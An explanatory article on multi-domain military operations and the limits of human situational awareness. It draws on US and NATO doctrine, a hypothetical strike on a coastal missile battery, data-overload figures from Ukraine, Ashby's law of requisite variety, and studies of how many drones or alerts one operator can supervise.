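# Multi-domain warfare and the limits of human situational awareness

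## What multi-domain operations are and what a commander must know

Multi-domain operations combine military forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace against one opponent at the same time. Armies have worked with navies since antiquity and with aircraft since the First World War. Over the past decade, the United States and its NATO allies have adopted the newer aim of combining all five domains within hours or even minutes, from headquarters in the field. In the US Army, this aim extends down to the headquarters of a division, a formation of roughly ten thousand soldiers or more.

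A commander who wants a satellite, a hacking team, a jet and a rocket launcher to work on the same target within the same 15 minutes has to know something about each of them, about the enemy, and about how the actions affect one another. Sensors supply more information than a staff can read, and armed forces have begun to hand parts of the work to software such as the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to fuse sensor data and manage targets. Whether this helps depends on which parts the software does and what the commander still needs to understand.

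### Five domains and one broad definition

A domain is a physically distinct part of the setting for a war that demands its own skills and equipment. For the borders between domains, a convenient reference is the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), an edition of the field manual on how the service fights. Land ends at the high water mark. The maritime domain takes in oceans, bays, islands and coasts together with the airspace above them, so it overlaps with both of its neighbours. Air runs from the surface up to the altitude where the atmosphere stops mattering to operations, and space begins where the atmosphere has a negligible effect on flying objects. (US Space Command takes responsibility from 100 kilometres upward.)

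Cyberspace is the only domain that people built. It consists of networks and the data on them: the internet, telephone systems, the processors inside other machines, and the relevant parts of the electromagnetic spectrum. Its hardware sits in the other four domains. Space and cyberspace depend on each other, since nearly all space operations rely on computer networks and satellites carry a critical share of network traffic.

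The Army revised the manual in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reproduces its definition of multi-domain operations as "the combined arms employment of joint and Army capabilities" with the aim "to create and exploit relative advantages". Those advantages should let the force achieve its objectives, defeat the enemy and consolidate its gains for a joint force commander, the officer in charge of units from several services. "Combined arms" means pairing different kinds of force so that each covers another's weakness, as infantry protects tanks in a town. A relative advantage can be any location or condition, in any domain, that opens a way toward the objective. Examples include a hill and an enemy radar that has stopped working.

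The definition is very broad. In the 2022 edition the Army wrote that "all operations are multidomain operations", reasoning that even small units depend on satellite navigation and communications they do not control. Taken literally, this means the term cannot distinguish one kind of operation from another. The more specific demands on a commander come from convergence, the idea of bringing together effects from several domains.

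### From AirLand Battle to the 2025 manual

After the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, American generals developed AirLand Battle as a way to stop a much larger Soviet force in central Europe. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, traces the term to the 1976 edition of the Army's operations manual and the full doctrine to the 1982 edition. Soviet units would arrive in successive waves, and aircraft and long-range ground weapons would attack the second wave while troops at the front fought the first. The doctrine linked two domains, air and land. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025), planners assumed a more or less continuous front line, with separate close, deep and rear areas.

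The United States used the doctrine against Iraq in 1991, and other countries studied it. By 2018 the US Army had concluded, in *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations 2028* (TRADOC Pamphlet 525-3-1), that China and Russia had spent twenty-five years learning to defeat the American way of fighting. They had built layers of long-range missiles, air defences and sensors to hold US forces at a distance and to separate the army from the air force and navy it relied on. The American habit of striking at length from air and sea before committing ground troops had become predictable, and it depended on control of the air and sea that was no longer assured. The Army proposed to compete short of war and, if war came, to penetrate the enemy's defensive network, break the links between its parts and exploit the gap, then return to competition on better terms.

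That pamphlet described a future force, and the 2022 manual turned the idea into instructions for the existing one. Richard Creed, who headed the Army's doctrine directorate, told Breaking Defense that it had to work with "the force that we have now". The 2025 edition kept the definition almost word for word.

Critics doubt that the concept will work against a capable enemy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 commentary which argued that nearly all multi-domain operations depend on assured communications in combat, and that military concepts tend to rest on overconfident assumptions about those communications. The Army answered that its wargames against peer opponents already assume broken and degraded links. That answers the charge of overconfidence, but it doesn't establish how much convergence remains possible when links fail. Under the 2022 manual, commanders may ask for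 air, space or cyberspace support at short notice, but they should not make it essential to the mission.

NATO's version is broader than the Army's. All members approved it on 19 May 2023, according to the alliance's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC). It covers "the orchestration of military activities, across all operational domains and environments", and adds that commanders should synchronise these with non-military activities. Commanders can orchestrate the units under them, but to synchronise with companies, aid organisations and civilian ministries they can only seek cooperation, as *Cross-Domain Command, Civil-Military Synchronization and the Role of CIMIC* (2026), from the CIMIC (civil-military cooperation) Centre of Excellence, explains. A NATO commander may therefore depend on a commercial satellite firm that takes no orders from the alliance, so an arrangement with the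 firm has to be in place before a crisis.

Britain first developed its own concept. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Multi-Domain Integration* (2020) said that Britain was not copying the US Army, given the difference in scale and ambition, and put more weight on working with other government departments, allies and the private sector. It also grouped cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum as a single domain. The ministry has since archived the document and adopted NATO's concept.

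### Convergence against a missile battery

In 2018 the Army described convergence as a process, the rapid and continuous integration of capabilities from all domains. Since 2022 it has described convergence as the outcome of using capabilities from several domains and levels of command in concert against a combination of decisive points. The target can be a system, a formation, a place or an enemy decision-maker.

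Suppose an enemy has placed a battery of anti-ship missiles on a coast to close a strait. The battery has truck-mounted launchers and a radar to find ships. A commander who wants to reopen the strait uses four capabilities, and each requires the commander to know different things.

1. A satellite detects the battery. The commander must know where the trucks stood and at what time, how sure the analysts are that these are launchers and not decoys or civilian lorries, who lives or works nearby, and when a sensor can next look.
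2. A cyber unit disrupts the radar. The commander must know whether the unit already has access to the radar's network, who may authorise the attack, how long the disruption will last, how anyone will confirm it, and what else runs on that network.
3. Aircraft jam the radar. The commander must know when the aircraft can arrive and how long they can stay, which air defences threaten them, and whether the jamming will also blind friendly radars or radios.
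4. A ship or a rocket unit fires. The commander must know which of them is in range and has suitable missiles, how long the missiles will fly, whether friendly aircraft are in the way, whether the launchers are still there and civilians are clear of them, and which sensor will check the result.

The actions support each other. The satellite supplies a location, the jamming and the cyberattack make it harder for the battery to aim at an approaching ship, and the missiles destroy the battery. The jamming and the cyberattack overlap on purpose, so that one may still work if the other fails.

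Timing is the hard part. The Army tells leaders to work out how long each capability takes to produce its effect, how long the effect lasts, and what happens if it does not occur on time. If the cyber unit can blind the radar for ten minutes and the missiles need six to arrive, the ship must launch within four minutes of the radar going blind. If it launches later, the radar will be working again before the missiles arrive. Air, space and cyberspace units also plan on different cycles, and political leaders may retain authority over scarce national capabilities.

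Myers (2025), in *Convergence in MDO*, calls the period when everything is in place at the same time a convergence window. Myers, an Army captain, teaches junior officers with a fictional campaign in which a carrier moves into position, bomber crews plan routes, space staff advise on satellite timing and cyber personnel prepare, all for one slot in the aircraft allocation schedule. A unit that misses the slot may lose the mission.

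The order of actions also matters. The 2018 pamphlet uses the formula "stimulate-see-strike" for enemies who hide. If the battery's crew keeps the radar off and the trucks under cover, the satellite may find nothing, but a feint might provoke the crew into switching the radar on. Jamming the radar at that moment could obscure the signal that reveals its position.

### Three levels of situational awareness

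Understanding the situation takes more than knowing the items on such a list. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She distinguished three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

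At the first level, the commander perceives that four trucks and a radar are at a known point on the coast, and that the image showing them is forty minutes old. At the second, the commander comprehends that the trucks are launchers, that they cover the channel a convoy will use tonight, and that the radar may also be feeding a second battery nobody has found. At the third, the commander projects that the crew will move soon after switching the radar on, so a missile aimed at their current position could hit an empty field.

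An error at a lower level of situational awareness undermines the levels above it. If a staff mistakes decoys for launchers, its projection will be unreliable, however good its reasoning. A staff can also plot every truck correctly and still not recognize that the battery is bait.

### Command and control, and the shared picture

Command and control is the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces. The authority deserves as much attention as the electronics. In the example, the commander may control the rocket unit, borrow the aircraft for an hour, and have to ask a distant headquarters for the cyberattack. When communication links fail, American doctrine relies on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and let subordinates decide how to achieve it.

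Headquarters try to keep everyone's knowledge aligned by using a common operational picture, a shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and other relevant facts. The battery would appear as a symbol on the coast. The display mainly helps with perception. The symbol may show where the trucks were an hour ago, and two officers looking at the same screen can draw opposite conclusions about what the enemy intends.

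Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the US programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. It includes many networks, data standards and software projects. The Air Force's part is called the Advanced Battle Management System, while the Navy has Project Overmatch and the Army has Project Convergence. In an early demonstration in Florida in December 2019, fighter jets, a destroyer, an Army radar, a mobile artillery system and commercial sensors shared data in real time to defend against simulated cruise missiles. In the missile-battery case, such a network would carry the satellite's coordinates to the ship without a chain of people retyping them. But the coordinates could still be wrong, and faster delivery would leave less time to check them.

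### The kill chain and what software can take over

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually divide it into six steps.

| Step | The missile battery |
|---|---|
| Find | A satellite image shows vehicles that could be launchers. |
| Fix | Analysts identify them and establish a precise position. |
| Track | A drone or another satellite follows them if they move. |
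| Target | The staff chooses the means of attack, checks the legal limits and the risk to civilians, and obtains approval. |
| Engage | The cyber unit and the aircraft blind the radar, and the ship or rocket unit fires. |
| Assess | New images show whether the launchers are out of action or need a second strike. |

The work is less sequential than the table makes it look. The cyber unit may need to start preparing weeks before anyone finds the battery, and tracking has to continue while the staff deliberates.

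Software can be used at any of these steps, so "automating the kill chain" is a vague phrase. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) more precisely separates four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In the missile battery example, a program might point the satellite's camera at the coast, classify the trucks as launchers and predict their next move, recommend the rocket unit rather than the ship, or send the firing data and guide the missile in flight.

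Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-step scale for decisions. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests one option and acts if a person approves. One step higher, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person. A decision-support system, which filters, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision, belongs in the lower half of the scale.

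But a system with a low score on decisions can still score high on the other functions. A commander may approve every strike personally and still see only the trucks that a program picked out, with the labels it assigned. The software then does most of the perceiving and comprehending, the first two of Endsley's levels, and most of the projection too if it also predicts where the trucks will go. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. The officer who once studied the image of the coast now has to judge whether to believe its label, perhaps without seeing the image.

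## How each added domain increases what must be monitored

Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who leads the US Army's 56th Multi-Domain Command Europe, wants his headquarters to be able to find, follow and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours in a large war, or about one a minute. In the same period, the force should also stop between 600 and 1,200 incoming missiles and drones. Carpenter gave these numbers at a press briefing in February 2026, which Wright's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (2026) reproduces in full. The range for incoming fire reflects what Russia has shown it can launch at Ukraine. The command set the 1,500 goal itself because it wants to overwhelm an opponent rather than match one.

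A multi-domain battle is hard to follow for four reasons. Sensors produce more data than people can read. Events in one domain change what matters in another. Events also unfold at different speeds in different domains, and some information stays hidden from the people who need it.

### Volume of data

Most of the figures on data volume come from the war in Ukraine. According to a March 2026 white paper on NATO's lessons-learned portal, where members share experience from operations, Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, these produce about 6 terabytes of data, and a commander sees about 0.006% of it, or about 360 megabytes.

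The 9,000 figure is fairly well supported. The white paper cites DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, and the figure matches the top of the range of 7,000 to 9,000 a day that a Ukrainian colonel, Ivan Pavlenko, gave Bloomberg, according to Censor.NET's *Drone war*. His range included drones that strike targets or carry supplies, so not all of them are used for surveillance. The count has since risen. Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported over 304,000 drone missions for November 2025, about 10,000 a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025).

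The white paper's figure of 6 terabytes looks far too low. It may come from the five or six terabytes a day that RNZ (2024) reported for one system, OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit project that collects video from drone crews. In August 2026, First Lieutenant R. Forrest Ansell Jr., a US signal officer who had advised Ukraine's forces, told a conference that Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes a day (DefenseScoop, *Back from Ukraine support mission*).

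Ansell's number is hard to check too. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI had stored 2 million hours of video since 2022, which is very roughly 2,000 hours a day, so an hour takes up about 3 gigabytes. If the 600 terabytes were all video of that kind, each of 10,000 daily missions would have to film for 20 hours, far longer than a small drone can fly. The total probably includes other sensors or much heavier recordings. Watching 2,000 hours of video once would take 250 people on eight-hour shifts, which an army could manage, but watching 600 terabytes of similar video would take 25,000 people.

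The 0.006% is the weakest of the three figures, because bytes do not measure relevance. A drone hovering over a field sends dozens of nearly identical pictures every second. If an analyst watches an hour of this and reports four launchers, with a grid reference and a time, the report might take up 100 bytes out of 3 gigabytes, or about 0.000003%, and the commander may have lost nothing of value. Bar-Yam (2016), in *From Big Data To Important Information*, makes the general point that a microscopic difference in the environment need not change what a large controller does. But a tiny share could also leave out the one frame that shows a second battery. A useful measure would count the facts in the data that would have changed a decision but never reached the commander.

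Officers describe the overload without such measures. At Carpenter's briefing for Dynamic Front, an artillery exercise with 23 NATO countries, his deputy, Colonel Jeff Pickler, called 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope". Stars and Stripes (2026) also reported his remark that the modern battlefield "is swimming in sensors and we are drowning in data". Pickler has a reason to stress the problem, because his unit is developing software to process the targets. The unit wants the software to agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95% of targets, which would leave 75 to 150 disagreements a day at 1,500 targets.

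In *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, Pawlak (2025) describes work inside a headquarters. Pawlak, a lieutenant, served as a battle captain in the 101st Airborne Division, one of the officers who keep track of current operations. In one exercise, a radio operator had to monitor more than 20 chat rooms. Reports came in through one chat and guidance went out through another. When people lost track, they often opened more chat rooms, each with some key fact that the others lacked. Every section added layers to the shared map in the Maven software until staff found it hard to use.

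This is one officer's account, mostly of training exercises, and Pawlak acknowledges that staff turnover and inexperience may explain part of it. But much of the excess he describes came from staff sections asking each other questions and passing on answers, so faster processing of drone video would not have removed it.

### Interactions, speeds and blind spots

Ukrainian units use Starlink terminals to communicate through satellites. Captain Josiah Turner told the conference at which Ansell spoke that heat from the terminals had exposed the units' positions. Officers monitoring the network and the ground separately would miss the danger, because the terminal would be working and the post would look well hidden. To notice it, someone has to consider the satellite link and the enemy's thermal cameras together. The Ukrainians had local firms make thermal covers for the terminals.

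Units in different domains also work at different speeds, and the slowest need their orders first, when the commander has the least information. A cyberattack that took weeks to prepare may work in seconds. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, sees a given stretch of coast for a few minutes, and may not return to a useful position for hours. A ship at 20 knots needs ten hours to cover 200 nautical miles, so the commander may have to send it before the satellite has confirmed that there is a target.

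An object's speed also affects how long a report of its position stays accurate. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 25 kilometres in forty minutes, while a bridge stays in place.

Headquarters face the same problem. Ansell warned that an enemy can detect and target a unit's antennas, cables or generators within minutes. In a recent test of the US Army's new command network, soldiers could still need 30 minutes to take down a command post, according to DefenseScoop. A staff that waits for signs of detection before moving may therefore leave too late.

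Classification rules can keep information from the people who need it. The National Academies' *Multi-Domain Command and Control* (2018) summarises a workshop at which Brigadier General B. Chance Saltzman of the US Air Force said that many rules on access to classified information date from the 1970s. Operators who work together hold different clearances. Under "classification by compilation", facts that are harmless separately become secret when combined, which is a problem for a common operational picture because its purpose is to combine facts. For example, a ship's position and the time of a satellite pass might each be shareable with an ally, but together reveal a planned strike. Saltzman suggested removing the details that make a report secret. The recipient could then act on the report, but would have less information with which to judge it.

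Other facts are hidden from everyone on one side. At the same workshop, Mark Maybury, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, described a drone attack on a Russian base in Syria, allegedly by Syrian rebels. Defenders in such an attack can count the drones and still not know who sent them. Cyberattacks may leave even less to see. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Attackers can also struggle to tell whether their own attack worked. If the coastal radar goes silent, the cyber unit may have disabled it, or the crew may have switched it off to hide.

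### Counting the combinations

The number of interactions can grow quickly as domains are added. Suppose three yes-or-no facts matter in each domain. In the air, they might be whether friendly aircraft are overhead, whether enemy air defences are on, and whether the weather allows flying. Three such facts give each domain 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Since any state of one domain can occur with any state of another, the totals multiply.

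| Domains | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Joint states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 512 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 32,768 | 15 |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 15 bits are 15 such answers. The 26 combinations of five domains are 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and the full set. AirLand Battle, with two domains, had one pair and 64 joint states.

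Each new domain adds three facts to monitor and multiplies the number of situations those facts can form by eight. With five domains, a staff can list all fifteen facts on one sheet of paper, but nobody can write a plan for each of the 32,768 possible situations.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, worked on the general theory of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated a regulator as something that stands between disturbances and the things it protects. A good thermostat keeps the water at one temperature whatever the weather does, so the water carries no trace of the weather. Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinguishable possibilities, and his law of requisite variety sets a limit on how much of it a regulator can block. In logarithmic form:

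V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety left in the outcomes, all in bits. If the disturbances are the 32,768 joint states (15 bits) and a headquarters has 64 prepared responses (6 bits), then V(E) is at least 15 − 6 = 9 bits. At least 512 different outcomes therefore remain possible, however well the staff chooses.

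If 64 responses must cover 32,768 situations, at least one response has to serve for 512 or more of them. The proof assumes that the same response to two different situations always leads to two different outcomes, so this response alone produces at least 512 outcomes.

The second step can be challenged because one response often works for many situations. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only change how often it moves at random, yet still finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who must answer each thrust with its own parry, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it from bites and blows alike. Burying a command post's equipment, as the signal officers recommended, works more like the tortoise's shell. *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for such passive protection by subtracting a further term,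 K, from the right-hand side. If good cover absorbed 4 of the 9 bits, 5 bits would remain, or 32 outcomes.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the law "a limited tautology", warning that people who take it for an empirical truth may overlook effective ways to control a system. That warning seems right for the military case. The 9-bit remainder depends on assuming eight states per domain; with four, there would be 10 bits of disturbance and a remainder of 4. The commander also may not care which of the 512 remaining outcomes occurs if the strait is open in all of them. But the calculation does show that the gap widens with each added domain where situations need different responses. With eight states per domain, it widens by 3 bits each time unless the headquarters multiplies its responses by eight.

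### Running the domains separately

Another reply accepts the law in full. If the domains hardly affect one another, five separate controllers can handle them. Each faces 8 states and needs to learn only 8 responses, but together they can produce 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 combinations, the full 15 bits.

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, gave a reason to expect this to work. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts, so each part behaves almost independently in the short run. In such a system, a central staff needs to watch only the interactions between parts. If three of the ten pairs of domains matter in an operation, and each pair has 64 joint states, the staff has 192 cases to consider instead of 32,768.

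In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) restate Ashby's law to say that a system must match its environment at every scale on which it has to respond. Their example is a large conventional army facing guerrillas, who can act in many different ways in small groups. A bigger central staff does not help the army much, because its small units need that variety themselves. This is a reason to let a platoon deal with its own village and keep headquarters for what only headquarters can coordinate. Matching the environment at every scale is necessary for effective control but not sufficient, according to *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022).

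When left to themselves, the staff sections in Pawlak's division sometimes each fought a separate version of the battle. This improved where the personnel and logistics sections pooled their figures in a joint function the staff called "G-14". A unit needs both soldiers and equipment to fight, so somebody had to track the two together. The two sections did this with a shared estimate, without anyone having to monitor everything.

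Convergence, however, deliberately creates couplings between domains. The ship in the earlier example had a four-minute launch window only because the plan tied its missiles to a cyberattack. A force that fights this way gives up some of the independence that would have made it manageable. Separate controllers can deal only with the couplings they know about. Before anyone connected the heat of a Starlink terminal with the loss of a position, each controller could have reported that all was well. Using separate controllers therefore makes the problem much smaller, but the centre must still find out which of the 26 combinations matter today.

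### Automation momentum

Software can reduce the volume and may help find couplings. The white paper on NATO's portal warns of a side effect it calls "automation momentum". Sensors produce more data than a staff can read, so the force automates the processing. That makes more data worth collecting, so commanders ask for more sensors, which create a new backlog.

OCHI's history fits the first part of this loop. The system began in 2022 to show commanders the video from all nearby drone crews side by side. RNZ reported that the team then realised the video was useful as a record and began to store it, and that by late 2024 it saw the archive as material for training AI. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that by 2026 Ukraine had opened an archive of more than 2 million hours of footage to allied governments and defence companies, with over five terabytes added each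 day.

At the Dynamic Front briefing, Pickler said his headquarters was drowning in data, and within the same hour Carpenter asked for more high-altitude and aerial collection platforms. The Army's new command network is meant to carry large volumes of data quickly to anywhere in a formation, but a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute objects that the plans assume enough staff to absorb it.

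None of this proves that better processing causes the demand for more sensors. Russian missiles and drones are reason enough to want them, and the loop is limited by, among other things, money and bandwidth, which frontline units in Ukraine already lack. Testing the idea would require checking whether sensor orders rise after processing improves, and whether the amount of material that staff still have to judge stays level or grows. If it does, the software will let a headquarters watch a larger area without reducing the work of the officer at the screen.

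## The limits of human attention and memory

An officer monitoring a screen can keep only a handful of facts in mind and work through one hard problem at a time. Faster sensors and networks do not change either limit. Psychologists have measured these limits since the 1940s, and engineers have used the results to estimate how many drones or alerts one person can handle.

### What overload does to each level of awareness

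At Endsley's first level, perception, overload means that people miss signals. They can also miss signals when they have too little to do. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour watch went on, and most of the decline in detection came in the first half hour. Automation can create similar conditions, because an officer who only has to step in when something goes wrong may sit through long quiet periods.

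Busy people also miss signals because they cannot look at two displays at once, and because under heavy load they tend to lock on to a few items and stop checking the rest, which Endsley calls tunnelling. Sometimes the information never reaches the person who needs it. Bates (2010), in *The Battle of Cognition against the Tyranny of Information Overload*, quotes an account of a friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan in March 2002. According to the account, the daily orders for air missions contained so much data that squadron commanders could not, or did not, pass much of it to their pilots.

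How badly two tasks interfere with each other depends partly on what they have in common. Christopher Wickens proposed in his multiple resource theory that people have several partly separate pools of attention. Sights and sounds draw on different pools, as do spatial and verbal material, and thinking and responding. It is therefore easier for an officer to follow a map while listening to the radio than to read two chat windows at once. But radio and chat messages both consist of words and require thought. On this theory, moving some information from the screen to the headphones should do more to help people notice it than to help them decide what to do about it.

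Comprehension, the second level, requires holding several facts in mind at once. People hold and compare them in working memory, a very small short-term store. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. The five-domain example in the previous section had fifteen yes-or-no facts. Even with the full list in view, someone still has to think of comparing particular facts, such as the third and the eleventh.

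Experience helps because it lets people group facts. A trained officer may treat four launchers, a radar and a crew as a single item, a battery ready to fire. This works for familiar patterns, but nobody had learned to group a satellite terminal with an enemy's thermal camera until Ukrainian units began losing positions.

Switching between tasks also takes time, because the person must recall where the other task stood. In laboratory tests with simple tasks, a switch usually takes a fraction of a second. Rebuilding a picture of a battle can take far longer, and a radio operator with more than 20 chat rooms, like the one in Pawlak's division, has to do it all day.

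Projection suffers when a staff spends all its available time noticing and connecting facts. It is easy to postpone because nothing alerts the staff when it forgets to ask where the launchers will be in an hour. The staff may discover the omission only when the missile hits a field the launchers have already left.

### Guiding a commander's eyes

Software could tell people where to look when they are looking in the wrong place. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, tested this in a simulated command centre. (C5ISR is a military abbreviation for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance systems.) Each of the 35 participants, who were cadets and student veterans at an American university, had to protect a convoy crossing hostile territory. They used three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display, while simulated operators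 flew nine drones and a simulated team carried out air strikes.

An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze on the main map. When someone overlooked an important event, such as the loss of a drone, or saw it but failed to act, the software showed a warning message or a flashing box. Everyone completed two trials, one with visual cues only and one that added a beep and a spoken message. The experimenters called participants away twice in each trial to solve an unrelated problem, as happens to real commanders.

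The score ran from 0 to 100, with half the weight on the convoy's condition and the rest on speed and on reporting late air strikes. In the researchers' statistical model, adding sound raised the score by 8.8 points. This is weak evidence because the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 18 points, and the researchers chose the model's variables using the same data, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

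Participants noticed 64.3% of major events without any prompt in the trials with sound, against 45.8% in the trials without it. The difference is odd, because the sound played only after a participant had already missed something or failed to act. Jei and colleagues suggest that the sounds made people more alert in general, but they did not measure alertness. The software had to step in about equally often in both conditions, so noticing more events did not lead people to act on them sooner. This is roughly what one would expect from Wickens's theory.

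Every group in the experiment received guidance, so there was no unguided group for comparison, though an earlier study by the same team had found that visual guidance improved performance. None of the participants was an actual mission commander. The single eye tracker covered only the map, so the noticing rates may leave out events that people spotted on another screen. Even so, people who had just trained for this one task apparently missed about half of the major events at first when they had only visual cues.

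Their eye movements fit with tunnelling. Participants who repeated the same long sequences of glances tended to score lower, and those with more varied patterns scored higher. But people may also stare at one part of the map because the mission is already going badly there.

### How many systems one person can supervise

In supervisory control, a person oversees several automated systems and intervenes when one needs help. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The usual formula is:

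FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, how long a system can run alone before its performance drops too far. IT is interaction time, how long a person needs to restore that performance. Suppose a drone can fly for 5 minutes before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 1 minute. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can instruct five more, so the fan-out is 5/1 + 1 = 6 drones.

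With six drones, the operator is busy for every second of each six-minute cycle. Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that this assumes the operator responds to every request immediately, never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and always attends to the right vehicle. The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent. None of these assumptions holds in practice, so vehicles have to wait.

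Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits one minute on average before the operator gets to it, the formula gives 5/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3.5, or three whole drones. That delay halves the number of drones the operator can handle, and three is still only an upper limit.

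A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. To compare these causes, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them serving or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

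The loss was smallest, at 36%, with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version was meant to prevent overload. It predicted when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended changes to the schedule, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

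These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. The experimenters also inferred lost awareness when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they would have counted an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it as unaware.

### A queue of alerts

Even an officer who notices everything will fall behind if alerts arrive too quickly. Suppose an officer can handle an average of 60 alerts an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to clear an alert, including the wait, is 1/(service rate − arrival rate). At 50 alerts an hour, this is 1/(60 − 50) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. At 57, it is 20 minutes.

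| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to clear one | Average number waiting or in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| Above 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When alerts rise from 50 to 57 an hour, the workload grows by 14% and the delay more than triples. The officer cannot save idle time from when the queue is empty for the next rush, and each rush takes longer to clear as arrivals approach capacity.

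The model assumes that alerts arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. One officer handles them in order, and none expires or gets dropped. Handling times vary at random around an average of one minute, with many short and a few long. If every alert took exactly one minute, the average delays would fall to 3.5 and 10.5 minutes. If alerts came in bursts, as they would in an attack that combines several domains, the delays would be longer. The averages are also long-run figures. If an officer started a shift with an empty queue and received 57 alerts an hour, the average delay would take many hours to reach 20 minutes.

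The least realistic assumption is that the officer always works at the same speed. Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, and the officer in the example passes that point at 42 alerts an hour. If strain reduced the officer's capacity from 60 alerts an hour to 56, the queue would never stop growing when 57 arrived each hour. The officer could keep up by checking each alert less carefully, but the model does not include mistakes.

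Carpenter's goal of 1,500 targets a day comes to 62.5 an hour. One officer who needed a minute for each would be 60 targets behind after a day. A second officer taking work from the same queue would cut the average time per target, including the wait, to under a minute and a half. Extra staff can therefore solve the problem easily when the targets are unrelated, but officers handling related targets have to consult each other, which takes up some of the time they gained.

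### One commander and about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can, although the fan-out formula looks discouraging for swarms. Under that formula, if each robot needs a minute of attention, one person can run 100 of them only if each can go 99 minutes without help. The small drones in a field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

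The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, as part of DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Two commanders took turns directing flying and wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, through a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. They mostly gave orders such as "surveil this building" rather than steering robots themselves, and the software picked suitable robots and planned the routes. Drones with low batteries flew back on their own, and people on the ground changed the batteries. On 16 November the opening plan consisted of eight such orders for 91 real vehicles, so in the formula the commander was supervising closer to eight systems than 91.

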